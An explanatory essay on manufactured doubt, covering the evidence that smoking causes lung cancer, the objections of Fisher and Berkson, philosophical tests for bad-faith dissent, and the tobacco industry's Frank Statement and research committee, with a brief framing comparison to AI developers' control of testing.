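# Manufactured doubt and industry-funded science in tobacco, lead and opioids, and the question of AI developers' control of evidence

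## Slow harms, causal evidence and the three cases

Manufactured doubt is doubt that someone spreads about a causal claim because the doubt serves an interest, regardless of the evidence. The best-documented cases come from three American industries. For decades, cigarette makers disputed that smoking causes lung cancer. The makers of leaded gasoline, which contains a lead compound to stop engines from knocking, maintained that nobody had shown that the exhaust harmed the public. Purdue Pharma, which sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin, told doctors that patients seldom became addicted. Governments acted decades late in the first two cases and years late in the third. People compare AI developers with these industries because the developers run many of the tests on their own systems and largely decide who else may run them. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the details of the older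 cases.

### Why single cases settle so little

When a worker breathes a large dose of poison and dies the same week, there is little dispute about the cause. The cause of a smoker's lung cancer is easier to dispute. The disease has a long latency, which is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of the harm. For smoking, it is about 20 to 50 years. Lung cancer also has other causes, so people who never smoked get it too. And most smokers, even heavy ones, die of something else. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, followed British doctors for fifty years and found that lung cancer killed about 4 in every 1,000 of the heaviest smokers each year. Over the whole period, it accounted for roughly one in eleven deaths in that group.

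Some people smoke until they are ninety, and a doctor who looks at one patient's tumour usually cannot tell whether cigarettes caused it. Researchers therefore have to compare groups, to see whether people with the exposure fell ill more often than otherwise similar people without it. The evidence can be overwhelming, but it never strictly proves the cause, because the groups are never quite alike. Honest sceptics can point to the differences, and so can companies with a product to protect.

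### Starting from the disease

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust and the tarring of roads, or cigarettes. Since cars, tarred roads and cigarettes had all become more common over the same decades, the trend alone could not be used to separate their effects. The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, both smokers, set out to do so. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that they expected the roads and exhaust to be the main causes.

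Doll and Hill used a case-control study for *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). In this design, researchers compare the pasts of people who already have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls), by asking both groups about their history. It suits slow diseases because the disease has already had time to develop when the study begins. Interviewers visited patients in twenty London hospitals and matched each of 709 lung cancer patients with a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, normally in the same hospital.

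Nearly every man smoked in 1948, so the most informative comparison is of the few who did not. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 controls (4.2%). Among the male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

How much extra risk does that imply? The usual measure is relative risk, the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A case-control study cannot give the rates directly, since the researcher decides how many sick and healthy people to include. But when a disease is rare, the odds ratio comes close to the relative risk. There were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers among the cases, and 622 to 27 among the controls, so the odds ratio is

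(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14.

Doll and Hill did not have this method. Looking back, Thun gives the same figure of 14 and judges it too large to attribute to bias.

A few months earlier, Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon and heavy smoker, had published an American study with the same design. Doll and Hill report that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer in that study were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other hospital patients of the same ages. Just over half of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the others.

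Case-control studies can mislead because patients misremember, and because an interviewer who expects smoking to matter may press a cancer patient harder. Interviewer bias was a serious worry in London, where the interviewers almost always knew which cancer they were asking about. The data happened to allow a check, because the interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had been inflating the answers, these 209 should have looked like heavy smokers, but their smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

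A slightly smaller share of lung cancer patients than of controls said they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%), the opposite of what would be expected if smoking caused the disease. Doll and Hill published this result and could not explain it, but they still concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer.

### Starting from the exposure

In a cohort study, by contrast, the researcher records the habits of a large group of people, most of them healthy, and then waits to see who dies of what. Because the habits are recorded before any diagnosis, the diagnosis cannot affect how people remember them. Such studies take years and need many participants. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, whose deaths they could trace through the medical register. After four and a half years only 84 had died of lung cancer, but that was enough to see the pattern because many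 of the doctors had been smoking for decades. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), a statement by the US Surgeon General of the day, gives the yearly lung cancer death rates per 100,000 men as 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 American men for the American Cancer Society and found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of men who had never smoked.

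The British study followed 34,439 men over half a century. Doll and colleagues found 0.17 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men a year among lifelong non-smokers. The rate was 1.31 for men who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 2.33 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 4.17 for those who smoked 25 or more. These rates are roughly 8, 14 and 25 times the rate among non-smokers.

Epidemiologists call such a climb, in which disease rises with exposure, a dose-response relationship. There may still be a threshold, a dose below which the exposure does no harm. The doctors' figures show no sign of one, since even the lightest smokers had about eight times the risk of a non-smoker. But results at high doses cannot fully establish what happens at lower ones. A manufacturer whose product gives small doses to a great many people can therefore concede the harm at high doses and deny it at the doses the public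 gets.

Even this study was slow to show the full harm, because smoking takes decades to kill. According to Doll and colleagues, researchers still greatly underestimated the total toll as late as the 1980s, because nobody had yet tracked a population that had smoked heavily since youth through to the end of life. Among doctors born in the first decade of the twentieth century, cigarette smokers died in middle age at about twice the rate of non-smokers. Among those born in the 1920s, smokers died at three times the rate.

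### What else could explain it?

A confounder is a third factor that could produce a link between exposure and disease without the exposure causing the disease. Burney records the statistician Ronald Fisher's suggestion that a person's genes influence both the taste for cigarettes and the susceptibility to lung cancer. This was a sensible suggestion to raise, and the doctors' data contain a real example of confounding. Heavy smokers in the cohort died of accidents, injury and poisoning at about two and a half times the rate of non-smokers. Doll and colleagues do not think cigarettes were the main reason, and point to heavier drinking and a willingness to take risks, which tend to go with smoking.

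A ratio of two and a half leaves room for that kind of explanation, and a ratio of 25 leaves much less. Hill made the point in a lecture that epidemiologists still cite, Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*. To account for the excess of lung cancer, a hidden factor would have to go so closely with smoking, and with the amount smoked, that someone should have been able to find it. Men who gave up cigarettes are a further difficulty for the genetic theory. Their lung cancer death rate in the British cohort was 0.68 per 1,000 a year, against 2.49 for those who carried on, and quitting does not change anyone's genes. (Fisher's defenders could answer that quitters were a different sort of person from the start.)

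Hill's lecture set out nine viewpoints from which to look at an association before calling it causal:

- **Strength:** how large the relative risk is.
- **Consistency:** whether different people have seen the association in different places and by different methods.
- **Specificity:** whether it is confined to particular people and particular diseases.
- **Temporality:** whether the supposed cause came first.
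- **Biological gradient:** Hill's term for dose-response.
- **Plausibility:** whether the biology of the day offers a mechanism.
- **Coherence:** whether a causal reading fits the known facts of the disease.
- **Experiment:** whether the disease becomes rarer when people remove the exposure.
- **Analogy:** whether something similar is already known to cause something similar.

Hill said that these nine considerations were not rules and that none was indispensable. His reply to the American statistician Joseph Berkson shows how they can be used. Berkson had noticed that smokers died more often of many diseases, and suspected a general flaw in the samples. Hill replied that if smokers' deaths from other causes were up by 10, 20 or even 50 percent and their deaths from lung cancer were up by 900 to 1,000 percent, the difference in size made the association specific enough.

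Checking for consistency also guards against relying on one favourable study. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew on seven cohort studies, and *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* reports that their combined death rate from lung cancer was 10.8 times as high in smokers as in non-smokers. The committee also had two studies by the American Tobacco Company that found no excess mortality among its workers, many of whom smoked heavily, but it set them aside. The company had compared people fit enough to hold a job with a general population that included the sick, and had not recorded which workers smoked. Although the studies followed thousands of people, these flaws made them nearly useless for judging whether smoking raised mortality.

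Hill ended by discussing when to act on evidence. All scientific work is incomplete, he said, and later knowledge may overturn it, but this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have" or to put off the action that it seems to call for. He wanted the standard of proof to depend on the decision. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, and replace a suspect oil in a factory on fair evidence. He would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, though he added that this did not mean answering every critic first. So by Hill's standards it was not absurd for a company to ask for a great deal of proof about smoking in 1950, but such a demand becomes a problem when no amount of proof would satisfy it.

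### Cigarettes, leaded gasoline and OxyContin

| Product | First strong warning | Industry response | Main public action in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950: case-control studies in Britain and the United States | 1954: the companies' "Frank Statement", a newspaper advertisement, disputes the evidence and promises research | 1964: the Surgeon General's report calls smoking a cause of lung cancer in men; warnings on packs follow in 1966 |
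| Leaded gasoline | 1924: workers die while making the lead additive | 1925: the makers defend the fuel at a conference that the Surgeon General has called | From 1973: the Environmental Protection Agency orders cuts in lead; a ban for road vehicles takes effect in 1996 |
| OxyContin | About 2000: reports of addiction and overdose from Maine and Appalachia | Purdue blames misuse, having told doctors since the 1996 launch that under one percent of patients become addicted | 2001: the Food and Drug Administration strengthens the label; 2007: a Purdue company pleads guilty to misbranding the drug |

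The years between a warning and an action in this table are not all delay, because a first warning may not be enough evidence to justify action. For cigarettes, one could count the delay from 1950, from the mid-1950s, when the cohort results arrived, or from 1957, when Britain's Medical Research Council judged the relationship to be "one of direct cause and effect". Some of the resistance also came from outside the companies. Thun notes that most doctors smoked, and the case-control design was so unfamiliar that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated to print one of the first such papers.

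The three products also posed different obstacles to research. Smoking is a consumer habit. People know roughly how much they smoke, and enough of them abstain to give researchers a comparison group. Lead from exhaust spread through the air that everyone in a city breathed, so researchers had almost no unexposed people to compare with. The doses were also small, which made it natural to dispute whether there was a threshold below which lead did no harm. Doctors prescribed OxyContin, and it relieved pain, so the practical question was how often patients became addicted and whether the benefit was worth the risk. Latency was a much smaller obstacle for OxyContin, because addiction can develop within months, and a study that followed patients on the drug could in principle have measured the rate in a few years.

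Much of what outsiders know about conduct inside such companies comes from the companies' own documents. Lawsuits forced many of them into the open, and whistleblowers and freedom-of-information requests produced others. The University of California, San Francisco, has run a public archive of these documents since 2002. It now holds more than 24 million from six industries, including tobacco and opioids, according to Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*. The documents are very good evidence of who knew what and when. Historians have used them to show that tobacco executives knew for decades that smoking caused cancer while they hid it from the public. But they are poor evidence of whether the writers' beliefs about cancer were true, which only studies of smokers can establish. The archive also over-represents companies that have been sued, and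 a written plan does not prove that anyone carried it out or that it worked. Chartres and colleagues, who want tighter limits on corporate influence, credit research on the tobacco documents with sweeping changes in policy. That claim needs evidence from outside the archive, as does any claim about how many extra years a campaign of doubt kept a product on the market.

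## What separates manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

Independent scientists had raised many of the objections to the first lung cancer studies before cigarette companies took them up. They argued that patients misremember, that hospital samples are unrepresentative, and that genes might matter. A careful statistician and a company's publicist could both make these objections. Whether doubt is manufactured depends on why people spread it. Honest dissenters believe their objections and would give them up if the evidence required it.

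Manufactured doubt is easy to confuse with lying, secrecy, ordinary scepticism and honest error. A liar says what he thinks is false, but a company can manufacture doubt with true statements such as "more research is needed", which is nearly always true. Secrecy keeps evidence from the public, whereas a company manufacturing doubt disputes evidence the public already has. A firm can do both, and hiding its own findings makes it easier to dispute everyone else's. An ordinary sceptic withholds belief until the evidence improves and can usually say what better evidence would be. A doctor who told patients in 1950 that cigarettes were harmless was wrong, but may have had nothing to gain by saying so.

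The historian Robert Proctor uses the word agnotology for the study of how ignorance comes about. He distinguishes three kinds of ignorance: gaps in knowledge that nobody has filled yet, ignorance that results from choices about what to study, and ignorance that somebody produces on purpose. His main example of the third kind is the tobacco industry. This third kind is broader than manufactured doubt because it also includes secrecy.

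### Five candidate tests

One possible test of manufactured doubt is whether the speaker privately believes otherwise. This fits the tobacco executives who knew that smoking caused cancer, but it would excuse an executive who had come to believe the company line, or a company that found a sincere sceptic and paid to publicise his views. The test is also hard to apply. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) consider a related account, which they call "depraved motivations", in which dissent damages science when its only motives are political or economic. They find it plausible as far as it goes, but argue that it misses people who sincerely believe a groundless objection, and that outsiders can seldom show that a scientist had no other motive.

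Serving an interest is part of what makes doubt manufactured, but plenty of sound science serves one too. Biddle and Leuschner use a 2007 case to test whether an interest is enough. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to much regulation, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the latest report of the UN's climate panel. Most people feel that something is wrong with this offer, but it is hard to say what. The institute wanted one particular result, but so do most scientists who run an experiment to confirm a theory. It had an economic agenda, but impure motives can help science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that researchers who want fame or money as well as truth can do better as a community than pure truth-seekers, because the wish to be first spreads them over more lines of research.

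A better test is whether the doubt would survive any evidence. But nobody can observe how a person would have responded to different results. Outsiders can only watch whether the doubter ever named a finding that would settle the matter, and whether the doubter asked for something else once somebody produced it. The philosopher Helen Longino has proposed a similar test, in which dissenters lose their standing when they fail to take up criticism. But honest people can be very stubborn, and somebody still has to judge whether a reply was good enough.

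Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway emphasize the goal of postponing action. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), they describe a "tobacco strategy" in which an industry can delay action without winning the scientific argument, as long as it keeps the argument looking unsettled, because an open question seems like a reason to wait. A cigarette executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway follow a few prominent physicists who carried the strategy from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. Delay is very often the purpose of manufactured doubt, but a regulator who insists on a second drug trial also wants to postpone action, and may be right to do so.

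The remaining candidate is a breach of scientific norms. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), the epidemiologist David Michaels, who later ran the US workplace safety agency, described "product defense" firms, consultants whom manufacturers hire to reanalyse unwelcome studies until the apparent harm shrinks or disappears. *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller, 2021) gives an example of a broken norm. In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybugs corn that carried an engineered toxin against rootworms, and nearly all of them had died after eight days. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs. Stopping early in this way is good evidence of manufactured doubt. But incompetent researchers break norms too, and a company with a large budget can manufacture doubt without breaking any, by paying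 for sound research that points to other causes.

The core of the definition is therefore the interest and the indifference to evidence. Private disbelief, a wish for delay and broken norms are signs of these, and some signs are much easier to document than others.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

Biddle and Leuschner try to avoid the question of motive by looking at inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Every standard of proof trades one of these errors against the other. Suppose a scientist calls a chemical harmful only if a harmless one would produce results at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more harmful chemicals. Hill was making judgements about inductive risk when he let the standard of proof depend on the decision, although he did not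 use the term.

In Miller's restatement, their account has four conditions, which together are sufficient to show that dissent from a hypothesis is damaging:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters will not tolerate risks to producers, and accept risks to the public instead.
- The two sorts of risk fall largely on different people.

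Miller applies the conditions to the decades of denial about smoking. If the deniers were wrong, people would die. The research the companies funded relied on dubious standards. The companies made large profits while the denial lasted, and most of the harm fell on smokers and people who breathed their smoke.

The account is about damage to knowledge, so a sincere dissenter can meet all four conditions. Biddle and Leuschner describe two kinds of damage. Scientists lose time to a stream of unhelpful objections, and some become afraid to work on a topic or to state their conclusions plainly. In 2005 the congressman Joe Barton demanded that the climate scientist Michael Mann hand over lists of funding sources, computer code and a history of his research. Barton had no authority to compel this, but Mann wrote that answering became "a major time sink" and required lawyers. Herbert Needleman, who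 studied lead in children, went through a comparable ordeal in the early 1990s.

### The case against any criterion

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, think that no available criterion reliably identifies bad dissent. Some of their counterexamples concern who gains from it. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who dispute the safety of childhood vaccines, work against the interests of the companies that make the drugs. These are among the clearest cases of harmful dissent, yet the conditions about producers do not cover them. As Miller points out, this does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that their conditions were sufficient, but it does mean that the conditions miss much harmful dissent.

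Their other main objection is that the parties to a scientific dispute often disagree about whether anyone has violated a standard, because what one group regards as a signal another regards as noise. An appeal to accepted standards may then just restate the majority's position.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014) also worry about what people would do with a criterion for identifying manufactured doubt. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they call the targeting of dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Science needs critics. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, for example, were in a small minority when they proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Even a perfect test wouldn't settle whether to ban the dissent, scrutinise it harder or discredit the dissenters, and some of these responses could worsen public distrust.

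Miller replies by rebuilding the criterion. He considers dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process (such as massive lobbying), distributes the risks of error unjustly, or uses evidential thresholds outside a workable range. Scientists could reasonably use a threshold of 7 percent instead of the customary 5, or even presume a substance harmful until someone shows otherwise. They could not use 45 percent, because that would let through results barely better than chance. They also may not choose a threshold knowing that it will probably rule out an unwelcome result, as the ladybug researcher did.

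This handles AIDS denial better, since the patients bear the risk whoever profits. But AIDS denialists say that the drugs cause the symptoms, so in their view treatment imposes the unjust risk. Thabo Mbeki used their view as a basis for health policy when he was president of South Africa. Miller's answer is to side with whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That seems right, but it requires judging the evidence, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place. It is also odd to call a claim scientifically deficient because it is unfair. Who is harmed by a mistake affects how much evidence one should demand, but not whether cigarettes cause cancer.

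De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue persuasively against any rule that would screen dissent in advance by its content, but their case is weaker against judgements made afterwards using a company's own files. Exposing a sponsor is also much milder than silencing a critic, because a journal can disclose who paid for a study and still publish it.

### Fisher's objections

All of these tests are hard to apply to Ronald Fisher. He helped found modern statistics and championed the randomised experiment. He also smoked, took fees from the tobacco industry, and disputed the link between cigarettes and lung cancer until shortly before his death in 1962. On 8 July 1957, two days after the *British Medical Journal* printed his first letter on the subject, a health minister told the UK Parliament (1957) that Fisher was "one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee".

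Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, starts from the sound point that if A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Years when Britain imported many apples also had many divorces, but nobody concluded that the apples caused the divorces. An experimenter can exclude the rival explanations by assigning A at random. For smoking, this would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and compelling another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher did not blame anyone for not running that experiment, but he thought that without it researchers had to work harder to rule out the alternatives.

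Fisher offered two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. The early stages of the disease might cause a slight chronic irritation that people soothe with cigarettes, so that the cancer would cause the smoking. He thought it more likely that a person's genes influenced both. His evidence came from studies of twins, which he reprinted in a pamphlet, Fisher (1959), *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 12 (24%) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half). When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other, Fisher answered the objection well with figures on a second group, mostly women. Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, only 4 differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of 26 pairs who grew up together.

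He also pointed to Doll and Hill's unexplained finding that a smaller share of lung cancer patients than of controls said they inhaled. Fisher obtained the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. If inhalers had developed cancer as often as non-inhalers, he would have expected about 445 inhalers among the male patients, but there were 399. He argued that people who inferred causation from the link between smoking and lung cancer had no right to ignore the link between inhaling and less lung cancer, though he did not seriously believe that inhaling protects anyone.

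Fisher's other arguments were worse. He ruled out cigarettes as the cause of the rise in lung cancer because the disease was rising faster among men, although smoking had increased much more among women. But women had mostly started smoking later than men, so most of their cancers were still to come. He admitted that genes could not explain the rise either, and said he had never claimed they could. *Causation, mediation and explanation* treats the rapid rise as an effective refutation of his theory. Strictly, the rise only shows that the theory needs some other cause for the trend, but that is a serious weakness when cigarettes would explain both the rise and the link between smoking and cancer.

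### Berkson and the hospital

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried instead about comparisons between hospital patients. He had shown in 1946 that these can create a link that does not exist outside the hospital. Suppose that half of a population smokes and that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. If hospitals admit non-smokers with other illnesses twice as readily as smokers with those illnesses, only a third of the control patients will be smokers, compared with half of the cancer patients. The odds ratio between smoking and lung cancer will then be 2 instead of 1.

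This was a real flaw in the method, and Berkson stated it precisely enough for others to check. Hospitals would have had to favour non-smokers fourteen to one to produce the ratio of about 14 in Doll and Hill's London study. The cohort studies avoided the problem because they did not recruit people through hospitals.

Berkson also thought that researchers should look at differences between death rates as well as ratios. Measured by difference, smoking seemed to be linked to more extra deaths from heart disease than from lung cancer, which he found suspicious. In the British doctors' study, the lung cancer death rates of the heaviest smokers and the non-smokers differed by 4 per 1,000 a year, and their ratio was about 25. An imaginary disease with rates of 10 and 6 per 1,000 has the same difference but a ratio of only 1.7. Both diseases add the same number of deaths for a health service to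 deal with, but the ratio matters far more for judging whether a hidden factor could be responsible.

### Cornfield's inequality

Jerome Cornfield, a government statistician, showed why in a 1959 paper with five colleagues. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reproduces the paper's argument that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the real cause is some factor X, then X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

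The reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that X is a gene. Let p be the share of smokers who carry it and q the share of non-smokers. Carriers have a risk R of lung cancer, and everyone else has a smaller risk s. Then

risk among smokers = pR + (1 − p)s

risk among non-smokers = qR + (1 − q)s

Cases among people without the gene make the two groups look more alike, so the ratio of these risks is largest when s is zero and only carriers get the disease. The ratio is then p/q, and it can never be higher. A few made-up cases show how demanding this is:

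| Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers with the gene | Gene multiplies risk by | Apparent effect of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 100 | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 8.3 times |
| 90% | 10% | no limit (only carriers fall ill) | 9 times |

If more than one non-smoker in nine carries the gene, the explanation is impossible, because more than 100 percent of smokers would have to carry it.

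The gene must also multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold by itself, and in practice its links to smoking and to cancer must both be stronger still. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) uses the American study by Hammond and Horn, where the relative risk was 10.73, and derives a limit on the apparent relative risk that a hidden factor can produce when its two links have a given strength. If both links equal 10.73, that limit is about 5.6. Both would have to be about 21 to explain the whole association.

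Fisher's twin data fall far short of this demand. They suggest that genes influence who smokes, but they do not measure how much more common any gene is among smokers, and they include nothing about cancer. According to Schield, Fisher never replied.

Later data allow the calculation on real people. Hammond matched 36,975 smokers with non-smokers who resembled them in age, religion, drinking, past illness and much else. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that only the smoker died of lung cancer in 110 pairs and only the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of 9.17. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.04 to 18.28 for this ratio, so even at the low end the gene would have to be five times as common among smokers to explain the difference.

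Fisher was partly right. Geneticists have found variants on chromosome 15 that influence smoking and also affect lung cancer directly. But Zhang and Small report that, among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of the risk variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. That effect is much too small to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Cornfield's inequality gives the minimum strength a hidden factor would need to explain an observed effect, but judging whether such a factor is likely requires other knowledge. Zhang and Small give an example of a large apparent effect that was not real. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling reported that terminal cancer patients on vitamin C lived for about 210 days, compared with about 50 for similar patients without it. But doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their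 illness. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a commentary that Schield quotes, complains that some people have also used the argument in reverse, to dismiss any relative risk below 3. Cornfield and his colleagues made no such claim. A small relative risk is easier to explain away, but that does not show that something else explains it, and if the exposure is very common, a small relative risk can mean a great many deaths.

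### One argument, two speakers

Fisher's doubt seems to have been sincere rather than manufactured. Gelman (2022), in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*, relays Proctor's view that Fisher was naive, while the cigarette executives had plenty of evidence that their product caused cancer. Fisher's fees prove little about his motives. Harford (2015), in *Cigarettes, damn cigarettes and statistics*, thinks Fisher's scepticism is as likely to have attracted the fees as to have resulted from them. Fisher also asked for two specific studies, as honest sceptics do, one of inhaling and one of genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers. He wrote that the simple theory would have to be abandoned if inhaling had no link with lung cancer, and that a strong link would fit the theory. Of his own explanations, he wrote, "I do not put forth any explanation as proved".

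Fisher's conduct was not always so good. He dismissed nineteen confirming investigations as repetitions of the same kind of evidence, and his main comment on the study of British doctors, which had a different design, was that it should have included a question about inhaling. He called the public warnings "terrifying propaganda". The author's note in the 1959 pamphlet lists his medals and professorships and praises his fair-mindedness, but does not mention the tobacco manufacturers. The epidemiologist Paul Stolley, in *When Genius Errs* (1991), thinks that Fisher's smoking and consultancy may both have influenced him. Stolley also describes how, even without being paid, people can come to believe an explanation is probable because it is possible, especially if they thought of it themselves.

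The inductive-risk test is inconclusive here. Fisher weighed the possible errors unevenly. He worried a good deal about frightening a hundred million smokers without certain knowledge, and said much less about what would happen to them if the warnings were true. But the smokers he wanted to spare were also the people who would be harmed if he was wrong, so at least in his own mind he was not trading the public's safety for a producer's profit.

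In 1972 Fred Panzer, of the cigarette makers' Tobacco Institute, wrote a memo describing the industry's strategy as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". He wanted to give the public alternative explanations, including that smokers differ from non-smokers in their heredity. Fisher had put forward the same hypothesis as a question for geneticists, with a study attached. Panzer recommended it as something to tell smokers, thirteen years after Cornfield's reply to Fisher and eight years after the Surgeon General's report, and it was useful to the industry whatever geneticists might find. A reader can't tell the two men apart from the hypothesis alone, only from their conduct: what each knew when he spoke, whom he was working for, and whether he had any use for the answer.

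## Industry research councils in the tobacco case

Panzer's 1972 memo includes a harmless-sounding strategy. In a passage reproduced on SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence, he credits the industry with "encouraging objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question". By then the cigarette companies had been paying for such research for eighteen years through an industry research council, a body that competing firms set up together to give grants to outside scientists. The research can be real and good, but the companies can use it to argue that the question must still be open because scientists are still studying it, and that it would be premature to act.

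According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943 to support their industry's position, and in 1954 the new tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. He may have brought some of the foundation's methods with him, but the tobacco companies had settled on their plan before he arrived.

### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

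In late 1953 newspapers were reporting experiments on mice that added to the case against cigarettes. On 14 December Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, brought together the heads of the biggest cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, according to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a website run by University of Bath researchers.

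The firm's president, John Hill (no relation of Austin Bradford Hill), had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. The historian Allan Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt 2007), an excerpt from his book, that Hill and his colleagues considered attacking the researchers personally, or simply assuring everyone that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both as shortsighted. Hill also distrusted advertising, because everyone knows that advertisers are self-interested, while scientists had a reputation for being disinterested. He told his staff to find the most vocal sceptics, especially those with another hypothesis about what causes cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* summarises the plan as a demand for more science, with a research group to show that the companies cared about the public.

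Three weeks after the meeting, on 4 January 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text, gives the run as more than 400 newspapers and the intended audience as 43 million Americans. Tobacco Tactics gives 448 newspapers. The audience figure estimates how many people the advertisement could reach, and nobody knows how many read it or believed it.

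The sponsors, fourteen cigarette makers and other tobacco businesses, conceded that "doctors of professional standing" had carried out the mouse experiments. They then credited four points to unnamed "distinguished authorities": that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes, and that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life.

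The second point was roughly fair at the time. Even Kessler (2006), the federal judge who ruled against the companies half a century later in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964. The fourth point was a bad argument because it counts against evidence from the national trend in deaths, but not against Doll and Hill's comparison of individual patients.

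The companies then called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised always to cooperate closely with those who safeguard it. They said they would pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through a joint group, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run the research, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the cigarette industry. The companies did not say what finding would persuade them that smoking causes cancer, or what they would do if their own research produced it.

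### How the committee chose its grants

Hill and Knowlton ran the committee for the companies and housed it one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. The scientist in charge was Clarence Cook Little, a cancer geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan, who had pioneered the inbred strains of mice that laboratories still use. Little held the post from mid-1954 until he died in December 1971. He had been interested in heredity as a cause of cancer long before the committee existed.

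The fullest description of the grants is *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, written testimony for the defence in the case that Kessler decided. McAllister was the organisation's last scientific director. He had worked there for 21 years and was still its paid consultant, so he had good reason to describe it favourably, but much of his account came from minutes and annual reports that the government's lawyers could check.

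In the 1990s, a researcher seeking a grant first sent a short application, which three members of the scientific advisory board rated. If the ratings were high enough, the researcher sent a full application, and two members wrote detailed reviews. The whole board then discussed the application and scored it from 1 to 5 by secret ballot. The staff funded the projects with the best average scores, though the director sometimes moved a project up the list to balance fields such as heart and lung research. A typical round had about 100 applications. The scoring rules had changed over the years, but the board had reviewed the grants since 1954. Its outside members came from universities, hospitals and research institutes, and none had worked for a tobacco company.

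The organisation resembled a government grant agency in these respects, but the companies kept their hold on it through the board of directors, which included their representatives and set the yearly budget. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. In 1978 the directors authorised the organisation's lawyers to make sure that projects stayed within its legal powers. For several years those lawyers reviewed some of the applications, and McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies.

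Another rule barred research with commercial implications, such as how to design a cigarette or whether some brands were worse for health than others. McAllister attributed this to antitrust law, which limits what competitors may do together. That may well have been the real reason, but the rule kept the scientists from studying which brands were more harmful, which many smokers would have wanted to know.

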